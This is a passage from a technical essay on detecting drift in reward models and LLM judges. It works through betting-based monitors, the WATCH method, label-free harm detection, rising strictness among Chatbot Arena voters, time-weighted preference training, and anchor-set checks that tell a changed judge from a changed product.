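Three disagreements in five labels are weak evidence, and the wealth is still far from 20. If the rate really is 40%, the wealth typically grows by 2.3% per label and reaches 20 after about 133 labels.

The gambler takes much longer to detect a change that comes late. While the rate is 30%, the wealth typically shrinks by about 2% per label, so almost nothing is left after 1,000 labels. Detecting a jump to 40% would then take about 1,090 more labels, compared with 452 for DDM on the same invented stream.

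Dividing the initial money helps. The gambler could start a separate series of bets at each of the first 2,000 labels, with 1/2,000 of the money in each series. The series started near the jump have lost little, and the total would reach 20 about 270 labels after the jump. Ville's inequality still applies because the gambler has added no money.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) presents a version of this idea that needs no end date. Liu, Prinster and Orabona tested it on simulated streams whose average rose by one standard deviation. An earlier betting method took a median of 24 observations to detect the change if it came immediately, but 216 if it came after 4,000 unchanged observations. When the change came late, the new method detected 90% of changes within 72 observations, while the earlier one needed 245.

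Some extra delay is unavoidable. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that if a method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change. An operator who can accept occasional false alarms could instead limit their average frequency to, say, one per 20,000 labels, which is one every 400 days at 50 labels a day. The worst-case delay would then not depend on when the change came.

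### How WATCH adjusts for new inputs

A betting-based test of the error rate can also raise an alarm when users only bring harder questions. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that adjusts for mild covariate drift, so that it can raise an alarm when the relationship between inputs and labels changes.

WATCH needs a score for how badly the model predicted each label. For classifiers, Prinster and colleagues use 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. The same score would work for preference pairs. If a reward model predicts a 77% chance that answer A beats answer B, the score is 0.23 when the rater chooses A and 0.77 when the rater chooses B.

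The monitor then ranks each new score among the scores of a labelled reference set. The conformal p-value is the share of scores, counting the new one, that are at least as high as the new score, with random tie-breaking. If nine of 99 reference pairs have higher scores, the p-value is between 0.09 and 0.10. When old and new data come from the same distribution, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the model's predictions get worse, low p-values become more common, and a gambler can profit from that with the multiplier

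b(p) = 1 + ε · (p − 0.5).

With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. WATCH divides its bets among ε = −1, 0 and 1, so it can also raise an alarm when predictions have improved.

To adjust for covariate drift, WATCH gives each reference item a weight proportional to

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

which is high for kinds of input that have become more common. Suppose 80% of the old pairs were in English and 20% in Spanish, and the new ones are half and half. An English pair gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a Spanish pair gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Now suppose the reward model scores badly (above 0.7, say) on 10% of English pairs and 40% of Spanish ones. Bad scores made up 16% of the old data and make up 25% of the new data, so an unweighted monitor would eventually raise an alarm. In the weighted reference set, bad scores also make up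 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 40% = 25%, so a weighted monitor would not. It would raise one if raters' preferences changed and the share rose to 35%.

These ratios are unknown in practice, so WATCH estimates them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80% probability of being new, the estimated ratio for that input is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

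A second martingale watches only the inputs, and the weighting begins when it detects a change. The two monitors together suggest a cause.

| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No alarm | No drift found |
| Change | No alarm | Covariate drift that the weights can adjust for |
| Change | Alarm | Inputs too unfamiliar to adjust for |
| No change | Alarm | Concept drift |

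The diagnosis in the third row is unreliable. If a new topic and new tastes appeared at the same time, both monitors would react and WATCH would attribute the change to the inputs. A change in inputs too small for the input monitor to detect could also be misdiagnosed as concept drift.

The Spanish example shows a bigger problem for reward models, because the monitor raises no alarm even though bad scores have risen from 16% to 25%. Prinster and colleagues can tolerate this because their models give a range of possible answers, which widens when predictions become less certain. A reward model usually gives a single number, and a policy trained on it would learn from the extra errors. An operator would therefore also have to track the plain error rate.

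### Delays and false alarms in WATCH's tests

Prinster and colleagues tested the monitor on three data sets, covering medical spending, bike rentals and superconductors. They created concept drift by shifting the labels of items with certain inputs. They compared the monitor with an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's predicted range. The table gives the average number of observations between the change and the alarm. In the first two columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. In the last two, false alarms come at least 20,000 observations apart on average.

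| Data set | WATCH (1% ever) | Error tracking (1% ever) | WATCH (per 20,000) | Error tracking (per 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected the changes three to five times faster under the stricter limit, but under the looser one it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. An unweighted martingale was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weights did not speed up detection. The changes came only 100 observations after deployment, and later changes would probably have taken longer to detect.

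The weights reduced unnecessary alarms. In one test on the medical data, later patients were younger and better educated, which made their spending easier to predict. The unweighted martingale raised an alarm, while WATCH narrowed its predicted ranges and raised no alarm.

On mildly corrupted images, WATCH raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the unweighted version, averaging 7.3 instead of 25.4 on handwritten digits and 12.2 instead of 34.3 on small photographs. It missed slightly more changes, with 2.9 instead of 2.4 on the digits and 6.6 instead of 5.9 on the photographs. On the most heavily corrupted photographs, it missed fewer changes than the unweighted version and detected the change after 130 images instead of 170.

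The practical version of WATCH compares every new item with the same reference set, so if that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every later p-value will tend to be too low. For their limit on false alarms, Prinster and colleagues therefore assume that the reference set is large enough to match the true distribution of scores, which is never exactly true.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona build on a different solution, which covers this sampling error by charging the gambler a small tax on every bet. A standard formula gives a tax of 0.043 for 1,000 reference items at 95% confidence. The gambler profits only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than that, so the monitor would miss smaller changes.

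### Detecting harm without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to detect rising errors from the inputs alone. They train a second model, the error estimator, on old labelled data to predict how badly the main model will do on each input. They choose a cut-off for flagging inputs as likely errors so that no more than 20% of the flags on old data are false. After deployment, the method tracks the share of inputs the estimator flags.

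Suppose the estimator flagged 20% of old pairs as errors, 16% correctly and 4% falsely, and now flags 30% of new pairs. If false flags still make up at most 4% of all pairs, at least 26% are real errors, so the reward model is doing worse. The actual method also adds margins for sampling error that remain valid however often the operator checks the monitor.

The monitor relies on the assumption that false flags have not become more common. If users bring a new topic that resembles difficult old ones but that the reward model handles well, false flags could rise from 4% to 14% and account for the whole increase. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption failed in about half of their tests, though often by less than one percentage point.

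The estimators predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining 10–26% of the variation in the main set of tests, but they could still separate large errors from small ones. In those tests, the researchers left certain groups out of the training data and then gradually brought them back. The method detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average of the estimated errors in place of the true ones detected 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false.

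Natural changes were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained classifiers on 2014 US census data from one state to predict who earned over $50,000, then tested them on data from other states and years. The method caught 48% of the harmful changes, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

The method could complement WATCH. In the Spanish example, an estimator that had learned Spanish pairs are difficult would flag more pairs as Spanish traffic grew, and could raise an alarm where the weighted monitor does not. But like any method that doesn't use labels, it would miss concept drift on familiar inputs.

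Using the reward model's own uncertainty instead of a trained estimator would be risky. Amoukou and colleagues suggest doing so for well-calibrated classifiers, but in some of Razin and colleagues' tests, reward models' accuracy fell while their score margins barely changed.

### Using WATCH on preference labels

Prinster and colleagues leave language models to future work, so we have to infer how WATCH would perform on a reward model from results on much simpler models. WATCH would first need new human labels, collected in the same way as those in the reference set. Suppose each reference label averaged three raters' judgments, as in HelpSteer3, but each new label came from a single rater. The new labels would be noisier, the reward model would appear to predict them less well, and WATCH could report concept drift even though nobody's preferences had changed.

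An LLM judge can reduce the need for human labels but cannot eliminate it. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a proof that correcting a judge's grades with a random sample of human labels reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a way to make this correction continuously. LLM judges grade every item, a person also grades a random selection, and the resulting estimate has error margins that stay valid at all times.

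Weighting also works only for inputs that could have occurred in the reference data, according to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026). If the reference set contains no Korean pairs, no weighting can make it represent Korean traffic. Even when old and new inputs overlap, the reference set can contain too few of the inputs that are now common. In the Spanish example, 1,000 weighted pairs are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones. If a topic grew from 2% of traffic to 90%, 1,000 weighted pairs would be only as informative as about 25 unweighted ones, because 20 of them would carry 90% of the weight.

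Embeddings make the overlap problem worse. Leong tried to calculate such weights from the embeddings of four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. For three of them, the embeddings separated old texts from new ones perfectly, so every old text received the same minimum weight and the adjustment did nothing, with no error message. Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers helped on one kind of change, but the labels had changed there too, so the test does not show how well the weights handle covariate drift alone. For a reward model, a few simple variables such as language, topic and answer length would probably be safer. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) proposes checking on new data that a set of weights balances the inputs before relying on it.

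Scoring how badly the reward model predicted each label is the easiest part, since the Bradley-Terry formula gives the label's probability. But WATCH monitors the labels only through this score, and different changes can cancel out in it. If raters began to disagree with the reward model more often about poems and less often about code, the overall distribution of scores could stay the same. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes the same limitation in a related test, where an alarm shows that the weights are wrong or the labels have changed, but either problem can occur without an alarm. A separate monitor for each major topic would help detect changes that cancel out across topics.

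If WATCH reported concept drift, the operator would still have to find out whether changed tastes, new guidelines or false labels caused it. Replacing the reward model would trigger the same alarm, and detecting a replacement requires a separate check of the scorer, such as the one *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes for LLM judges.

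## Rising standards among Chatbot Arena voters

A monitor for concept drift is useful only if people's judgments of the same answers change over time. This is hard to measure on an ordinary chatbot, because its model, its users and their questions all change at once. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) partly avoided this problem by using records from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models. Voters increasingly rejected the answers of unchanged models, but in 2024, when they did choose between two answers, they chose much as before.

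### Votes on models that did not change

A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt and gets answers from two models that the site selects. The visitor then votes for one answer, calls it a tie, or says that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only afterward, so a model's reputation should have little influence on the vote.

Chen and colleagues used the public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes comparing two frozen models, meaning either open-weight models published as a single release or dated versions that the vendor promised not to change, such as gpt-4-0314. They excluded names like gemini-pro, which can point to a new model at any time. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

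They describe a vote with a simple model. The voter perceives the quality of the two answers as q_a and q_b, and has a threshold t, the lowest quality that he or she will accept. The vote is "both are bad" if

max(q_a, q_b) < t.

A voter rejects both answers if both fall below the voter's threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. If the qualities are 5 and 6, a voter with a threshold of 4 picks the second answer and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. Rejecting both is an absolute judgement because it compares the answers with a standard, while picking the better one is a relative judgement that only compares them with each other.

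Voters may choose "both are bad" more often for a fixed pair of models for three reasons. They may raise their threshold for an acceptable answer. They may read more closely and notice more flaws. Or the answers may get worse, because the prompts are harder or the site runs the models differently. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in either of the first two cases, because the two cannot be told apart from the votes.

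### More rejections, but the same ranking

The researchers gave each pair of models its own baseline and measured how the votes on that pair changed over time, so the arrival of better models could not directly affect the result. The table gives the changes in percentage points per month.

| Outcome | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
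| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of wins | +0.13 | 0.00 |

"Both are bad" averaged 17.1% of the votes, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The monthly figure mainly describes 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes. Over 15 months, that figure would add up to about 26 points, but the month-by-month estimates show a total rise of 17.8 points.

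The finding that the ranking was stable also depends on the 2024 data. That year, the stronger model's share of wins changed by between −1.9 and +1.9 points (95% interval), while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points before partly recovering. The cause of that fall is unclear because those months had few votes, on a small set of early models.

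Across the whole site, the effects of better models and stricter voters on the rejection rate nearly cancelled out. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, with ties counting as half. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so a developer watching only the rejection rate would not have seen that the models had improved.

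### The same voters became stricter

The rise could have come from a changing mix of voters, with sceptics replacing enthusiasts. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed individual voters through an identifier in the log, derived from their network address. Among 24,508 identifiers active for at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. For votes cast under the same identifier on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

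Newcomers were stricter too. The chance that a newcomer's first recorded vote on a given pair was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. Replacing experienced raters with new ones would therefore not have restored the old standard.

Voters weren't harsher just after seeing a strong model, so their standards seem to have risen slowly. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge each answer against a standard formed by all the AI they have used. The data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the average model on the site improved at a nearly constant rate. Anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well.

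### Checks on prompts, serving and the voting page

The most serious alternative to rising standards is that prompts have become harder. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports long-term shifts in what Arena's visitors ask about, and its simulation shows that such shifts can make the rankings unreliable once Arena retires models. Tracking individual voters over time does not rule this out, because the same person can learn to ask harder questions.

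Chen and colleagues adjusted for each prompt's language, length and difficulty tags, and for whether the conversation continued. This lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. The table shows how the trend varied across narrower sets of votes.

| Votes included | Average share of "both are bad" | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 17.1% | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts, single question | 14.7% | 1.30 |
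| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | 13.0% | 1.41 |
| Two open-weight models | 23.2% | 2.12 |
| Two models with stable answer length | 11.9% | 1.16 |

The log contains no prompt text, so some kinds of difficulty may go unmeasured. Chen and colleagues calculated that missing features as closely tied to the trend as the measured ones could account for the whole trend only if all prompt features together explained 23% of the variation in votes. The measured features explain 2%. Changes in prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the entire rise, but harder prompts could still account for part of it.

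A model with frozen weights can still answer differently over time, because the site or the vendor can change its instructions or length limit. Of the 40 models the researchers checked, only eight had a stable answer length. Llama-3-70b's answers grew by 5.9% a month although its weights were fixed, so either its settings or its prompts must have changed. The rejection rate rose more slowly among pairs of length-stable models, but their average rate was also lower. In every row of the table, the monthly rise is roughly a tenth of the average rate, so the slower rise doesn't necessarily mean that changes in serving caused part of the trend.

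Programmers also changed the code of the voting page 56 times. Between these changes, the share rose by 1.03 points a month. The jumps at the eleven largest changes were no bigger, on average, than those at arbitrary dates. However, the share jumped by 8.7 points around 7 August 2024, when traffic surged. Standards are unlikely to rise that much overnight, so new visitors or unusual prompts seem a better explanation. Without the final week, the overall trend is 1.56 points a month.

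### Subtracting the drift that all models share

Of 18 frozen models with enough votes, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. Anyone tracking these models one at a time would have concluded that nearly all were getting worse.

To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from pairs that excluded the model being measured, then subtracted it from that model's results. Suppose people reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 24% in July, while the share on other frozen pairs rises by 8 points. Only one point of the model's nine-point rise is then specific to that model. Across the 18 models, this correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

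The correction works whether voters became stricter or prompts became harder, since both would affect all the models. That makes it useful for repairing a metric, but its success does not show that the voters caused the drift. Saved prompts with saved answers would be a stricter reference, because the questions could not change either. (An anchor set can reveal changes in an LLM judge in a similar way.)

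A fixed reference is needed even when several raters judge the same items. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of people who scored an AI agent, the two-week batch explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Overlapping assignments can reveal that one reviewer is stricter than another, but if all the reviewers become stricter together, the scores look the same as if the agent had got worse.

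### Why another analysis found stable preferences

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) also examined Chatbot Arena and found no such drift. For 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, Lee measured the preference margin, which is how far a model's share of wins is from 50%. Early margins correlated with final margins at 0.93 and did not systematically shrink toward zero.

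Lee excluded votes in which neither answer won, and these were the votes that changed most in Chen and colleagues' data. The invented votes below, all on a single pair, show how both findings can be correct.

| Period | Stronger model wins | Weaker model wins | Tie | "Both are bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Late | 32 | 16 | 20 | 32 |

Rejections have risen by 12 points, but the stronger model still wins two thirds of the decisive votes. Lee's comparison could have missed small changes in that share, since a share estimated from 50 votes has a standard error of about 7 points. Chen and colleagues' much larger sample from 2024 is better evidence that the relative judgements held steady.

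### Which labels go out of date

The Bradley-Terry formula does not include the threshold t, so the target of a reward model trained on preference pairs can stay the same even as people reject far more answers. Testing the model against new pairwise labels should then show no drop in agreement, and there would be no reason to retrain it.

The training data can still change. If a developer discards "both are bad" votes, the data will lose more of the prompts that both models answer badly as voters' standards rise, so new training pairs will contain fewer hard questions. Requiring raters to choose an answer in every comparison avoids this. Chen and colleagues suggest asking separately whether each answer is acceptable.

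Thumbs-up data are more vulnerable to rising standards than pairwise votes are. Suppose the chance of a thumbs-up is sigmoid(q − t), where q is the answer's quality and t is the voters' standard. In 2023, t is 0, and an answer of quality 1.0 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time. In 2024, t is 0.6, and a better answer, of quality 1.3, gets one only 67% of the time. A reward model trained on both years without dates could learn to prefer the worse answer.

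Fixed cut-offs on the score also go out of date. In 2023, a developer might have decided to show users only answers that scored at least 1.0, expecting users to accept an answer at the cut-off 73% of the time. By 2024, users would accept that answer 60% of the time, even if the reward model still ranked every answer correctly. Estimating t each month from new ratings of the same saved answers would correct both problems, if the threshold moves equally for all kinds of answers.

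A change as slow as Arena's is also easy to miss from week to week. With 1,000 votes a week, rejections would rise by about 0.4 percentage points from one week to the next, which is well below the standard error of 1.7 points. Between two weeks six months apart, the rise would be about 10 points.

### Changed standards or changed values

Raising the threshold for an acceptable answer is a standard change, while a value change alters how people weigh an answer's qualities. Suppose a voter scores answers by accuracy plus w times warmth. Answer A has an accuracy of 3 and a warmth of 1, and answer B has an accuracy of 2 and a warmth of 3. With w = 1, the totals are 4 and 5, so the voter prefers B. Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 makes both answers unacceptable, but the voter still prefers B. If w falls to 0.3, the totals are 3.3 and 2.9, and the voter now prefers A. The reward model needs to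 learn a new ranking only in this last case.

Arena's votes show a clear standard change, if the term includes closer reading. They are weaker evidence of a change in values. If voters had come to prefer concise answers, stronger models that write concisely would have won more often and wordy ones less often, and these changes could have cancelled out in the overall share. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled figure could hide such shifts.

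The most direct way to detect a change in values would be to have the same people compare the same answers again, but some of their choices would differ by chance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not express a settled preference. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. However, people whose values have changed will also look inconsistent, so excluding inconsistent raters from a drift monitor could hide the change it is meant to detect.

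Repeating some comparisons both within a session and months later would help distinguish carelessness from changing standards. If people reverse 12% of their choices within an hour and 20% after six months, carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the extra 8 points. Even a consistent change in labels may not reflect a change in values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters can understand "helpful" as informative or as emotionally supportive, so new instructions could change which meaning they use.

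Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in the reasoning behind people's choices in their kidney-allocation study. They fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions. The predictions matched less closely as the time between sessions grew, over a period of up to two weeks. If random inattention were the only cause, predictions from sessions a few days apart would differ as much as those from the first and last. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which could mean they had settled on a principle or grown tired of the task.

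### Repeated surveys of what people want

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence over a longer period, from 160 people surveyed seven times over 13 weeks. They gave 83,024 ratings of everyday preferences, such as food and work style. In each survey, participants named an event planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again in the next survey.

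Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% came with a large change, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This percentage depends heavily on the three-point cut-off. It rises to 69.6% with a one-point cut-off and falls to 6.6% with a four-point cut-off.

These figures show that people's stated preferences can change a lot in two weeks, but not that the events caused the change. The main estimate leaves out delayed and cancelled events, which would have been a natural comparison group. Most participants (86.9%) worked in data annotation or AI training, so they resemble the people who label preference pairs, but they were rating their own lives rather than a chatbot's answers.

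Changes in individuals matter most for a personalised reward model. Li and colleagues describe a user who likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice. A score based on her old preference would rank the answers wrongly. In a reward model for a whole population, someone else's opposite change might offset hers. Li and colleagues also tested language models on simulated conversations that mentioned such events without stating the new preference. On a sample of 200 questions, adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 percentage points, so asking users what they now want may be better than inferring it.

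### Giving old preferences less weight

If preferences have changed, a developer must decide what to do with the old labels. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, describe an early method, first posted in 2024. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their version, non-stationary DPO, lets the scores in the Bradley-Terry model depend on time and multiplies the training penalty for each pair by

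γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present, t is now the time step of the label, and γ is between 0 and 1. The same weights can be used to train an ordinary reward model. With γ = 0.95, the newest labels have a weight of 1 and those from 50 steps earlier have a weight of 0.08.

Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on simulated data covering 100 time steps. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the early pairs and another labelled the later ones. In another, the preferences shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted the current preferences up to about 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO, with the largest gains when the change was strong and recent. It matched ordinary DPO on data without drift.

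The weighting reduces the statistical information in the data. At γ = 0.95, 10,000 pairs spread evenly over 100 steps are about as informative as 3,900 equally weighted ones, which could matter for a smaller data set. The developer must also choose γ without knowing when preferences changed. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer in practice would first have to find.

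More fundamentally, the weights depend only on a label's age, so they adapt the model to the newest labels whether people's values have changed, the chatbot has changed what its users like, or the company has hired different raters. Recent false labels would also get the most weight, so a developer should establish why the labels changed before using this method.

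## Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Chatbot Arena's voters became stricter while the models stayed the same. LLM judges can become stricter too, and much more suddenly. Companies often have an LLM judge grade their product's answers and track the average grade. If the average falls, the product may have got worse, or a vendor may have replaced the judge with a new version. A company that misidentifies the cause may waste effort rolling back a product that works, or blame the judge for a real fault and leave users with bad answers.

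*Who Drifted*, a June 2026 study by Yitao Li, separates the two cases by having the judge regrade some old answers at regular intervals. The answers never change, so if their grades shift, the judge must have changed.

### Two judges and an ambiguous alarm

In Li's design, a cheap LLM judge grades every answer and a stronger, more expensive one grades a random sample, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference between their grades on the sample is used to correct the cheap judge's overall average. Suppose the cheap judge gives all the answers an average of 0.70, but grades the sampled ones an average of 0.20 higher than the strong judge does. The corrected average is 0.50, an estimate of the average the strong judge would have given all the answers.

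The main monitor uses test martingales, which track how much money a bettor would have after repeatedly betting that quality has fallen. It runs a separate martingale for each combination of topic and criterion, such as the helpfulness of creative writing. A martingale tends to grow once the corrected grades are more than 0.05 below their level in a healthy period. Six topics and five criteria give 30 martingales, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches 300 times its starting value. Each has at most a 1 in 300 chance of doing this by luck, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

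That limit holds only if the strong judge stays the same. If it becomes harsher, the monitor can report a decline in a product that hasn't changed.

### Grading the same answers again

Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside an anchor set of answers that people have already graded. Li's main tests used 200. After every fifth answer from the product, the current strong judge grades one anchor picked at random, and a second monitor calculates the gap

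g = (y − h + 1) / 2,

where y is the judge's new grade and h is the old human grade. If the two agree, g is 0.5. If the judge gives 0.50 to an answer that people graded 0.75, g is 0.375.

The monitor compares g with q, the average gap when the judge first graded the whole anchor set, so the judge doesn't have to agree with people. If q was 0.52, the judge was slightly more generous than people from the start, and only a departure from 0.52 counts as a change.

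For each criterion, the monitor runs one series of bets that the judge has become harsher and another that it has become more lenient. Each new gap multiplies the money in the two series by

1 + λ(q − g) for harsher, and 1 + λ(g − q) for more lenient.

The stake, λ, depends only on earlier gaps. With λ = 1 and q = 0.52, a gap of 0.375 multiplies the "harsher" series by 1.145 and the "more lenient" series by 0.855. If the judge hasn't changed, both multipliers average 1. Five criteria give ten series, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100 times its initial value, which again limits the chance of a false alarm to 10%.

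A change in the product cannot affect these bets, because the gap depends only on the 200 old anchor answers, their human grades and the current judge. Even if the chatbot starts writing nonsense, the judge will still grade the same anchor answers.

Human grades add little to detecting a change in the judge. They are the same before and after the change, so they cancel out of the comparison. If the judge's average grade for the anchors falls by 0.10, the average gap between the judge's grades and the human grades also falls by 0.10. Subtracting the human grades can reduce noise, but subtracting the judge's own first grade for each anchor would usually reduce it more. The human grades become useful after an alarm, when the operator has to decide whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one.

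### The guard window

The two monitors together produce one of three verdicts. If neither raises an alarm, the verdict is "none". If the main monitor raises an alarm, the operator waits for a set number of further answers, the guard window. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the window closes, and "system" if it doesn't. An anchor alarm on its own also gives "judge".

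Here is an invented sequence with a guard window of 300 answers.

| Answers so far | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | The vendor makes the judge harsher | none |
| 1,400 | The main monitor raises an alarm | waiting |
| 1,550 | The anchor monitor raises an alarm | judge |
| 1,700 | The window would have closed | – |

If the anchor alarm had come at 1,750, the verdict at 1,700 would have been "system", and the operator would have searched a healthy product for faults. A window of 50 would have led to the same mistake at 1,450. But a longer window also delays the verdict when the product really is at fault. Collecting 300 answers takes a few minutes for a chatbot that writes thousands an hour, but three days for one that writes 100 a day.

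A harsher judge therefore affects both monitors, and the verdict is wrong if the anchor alarm comes more than one guard window after the main alarm. Sampling more answers helps the main monitor detect product faults, but it also makes that monitor react sooner to a changed judge, so the operator may also have to rescore anchors more often.

The size of the change also affects the detection delay, because the stake has an upper limit. If q is near 0.5, λ cannot exceed about 2, or a single gap could make the money negative. A judge that lowers its grades by 0.152 lowers the average gap by 0.076, so each anchor multiplies the money by at most about 1.15 on average. At that rate, the money takes about 33 anchors to reach 100, or 165 answers at one anchor per five. Li measured a median delay of 370 answers for a judge change whose maximum shift was 0.152. For an artificial shift of 0.25, the same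 calculation gives about 105 answers, and the measured delay was 120.

In tests with the artificial shift and a guard window of 50, the verdict was "judge" in all 60 runs when the judge regraded one of 200 anchors after every fifth answer. When it regraded one of only 50 anchors after every 20th answer, the median delay rose from 120 to 420 answers, and the verdict was "product" in 48 of the 60 runs.

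If the judge and the product both change, the rule has no verdict for both. When both monitors raise an alarm, it returns "judge" if the anchor alarm comes in time and "system" if it comes too late. "Judge" takes priority because the main monitor's evidence comes from a judge that the operator can no longer trust. But the rule also counts anchor alarms from long before the main alarm, so after one judge change it would return "judge" for every later decline in the product until the operator measured a new baseline and restarted both monitors.

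### Results for two real judge changes

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts. In each run, Li drew a stream of 1,200 items and introduced a change after the first 300. The strong judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced the original judge. The new judge was more lenient on most criteria, by up to 0.072. With 200 anchors and one regrading per five items, the verdict was "judge" in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. The other ten summary runs ended with "none". With 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 items, only four of 60 runs detected the change on either data set.

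This change was not attributed to the product in any run, partly because the main monitor detects only falling grades and the new judge raised most of them. A more lenient judge is still dangerous because it can hide a real decline in the product.

The other test used the same model with a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower grade whenever two grades seemed equally suitable. This lowered most grades, so it could trigger the main monitor. The table shows how many runs wrongly ended with "system".

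| Guard window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the longest window, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. (The paper's text reports 240 of 240 for summaries, but its table lists 120 runs.) The stricter prompt lowered summary grades by up to 0.23, so the anchor alarm's median delay was only 205 items.

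In half of these runs, the product had also got worse, but "judge" still counted as the correct verdict. Seven of the ten errors on chatbot answers came from this half, so "system" was partly right in those runs. When only the product had changed, the method returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries. It missed the fault in most of the others.

The high counts are evidence about only two changes to one company's judge. Each set of 60 runs drew different samples from the same stored grades, so the runs show how much the results depend on which samples were drawn, but not how many other judge changes the anchors would catch.

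The stored grades also made the task slightly easier. An anchor that came up twice got the same grade unless the judge had changed, whereas a live LLM judge may grade the same answer differently each time. The baseline q would then contain a small error, which could eventually make the betting signal a change that hadn't happened. Grading each anchor several times at the start would reduce this error.

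### A rolling z-test and Page-Hinkley on the same anchors

Li also ran two simpler detectors on the anchor gaps. The first, a z-test at the 5% level, compared a rolling window of recent gaps with the baseline after every new observation. The second, Page-Hinkley, had its threshold set on 60 separate unchanged streams to keep false alarms near 10%. The table gives the results on chatbot answers.

| Detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected | Artificial shift detected |
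|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 100% |

The z-test is useless here because it tests repeatedly at the 5% level. In 16 of 60 runs it raised an alarm before the judge had changed, and these runs don't count as detections. Excluding early alarms probably also explains why the betting method detected the new version in 97% of runs here but in all 60 above, because two of those 60 alarms seem to have come before the change.

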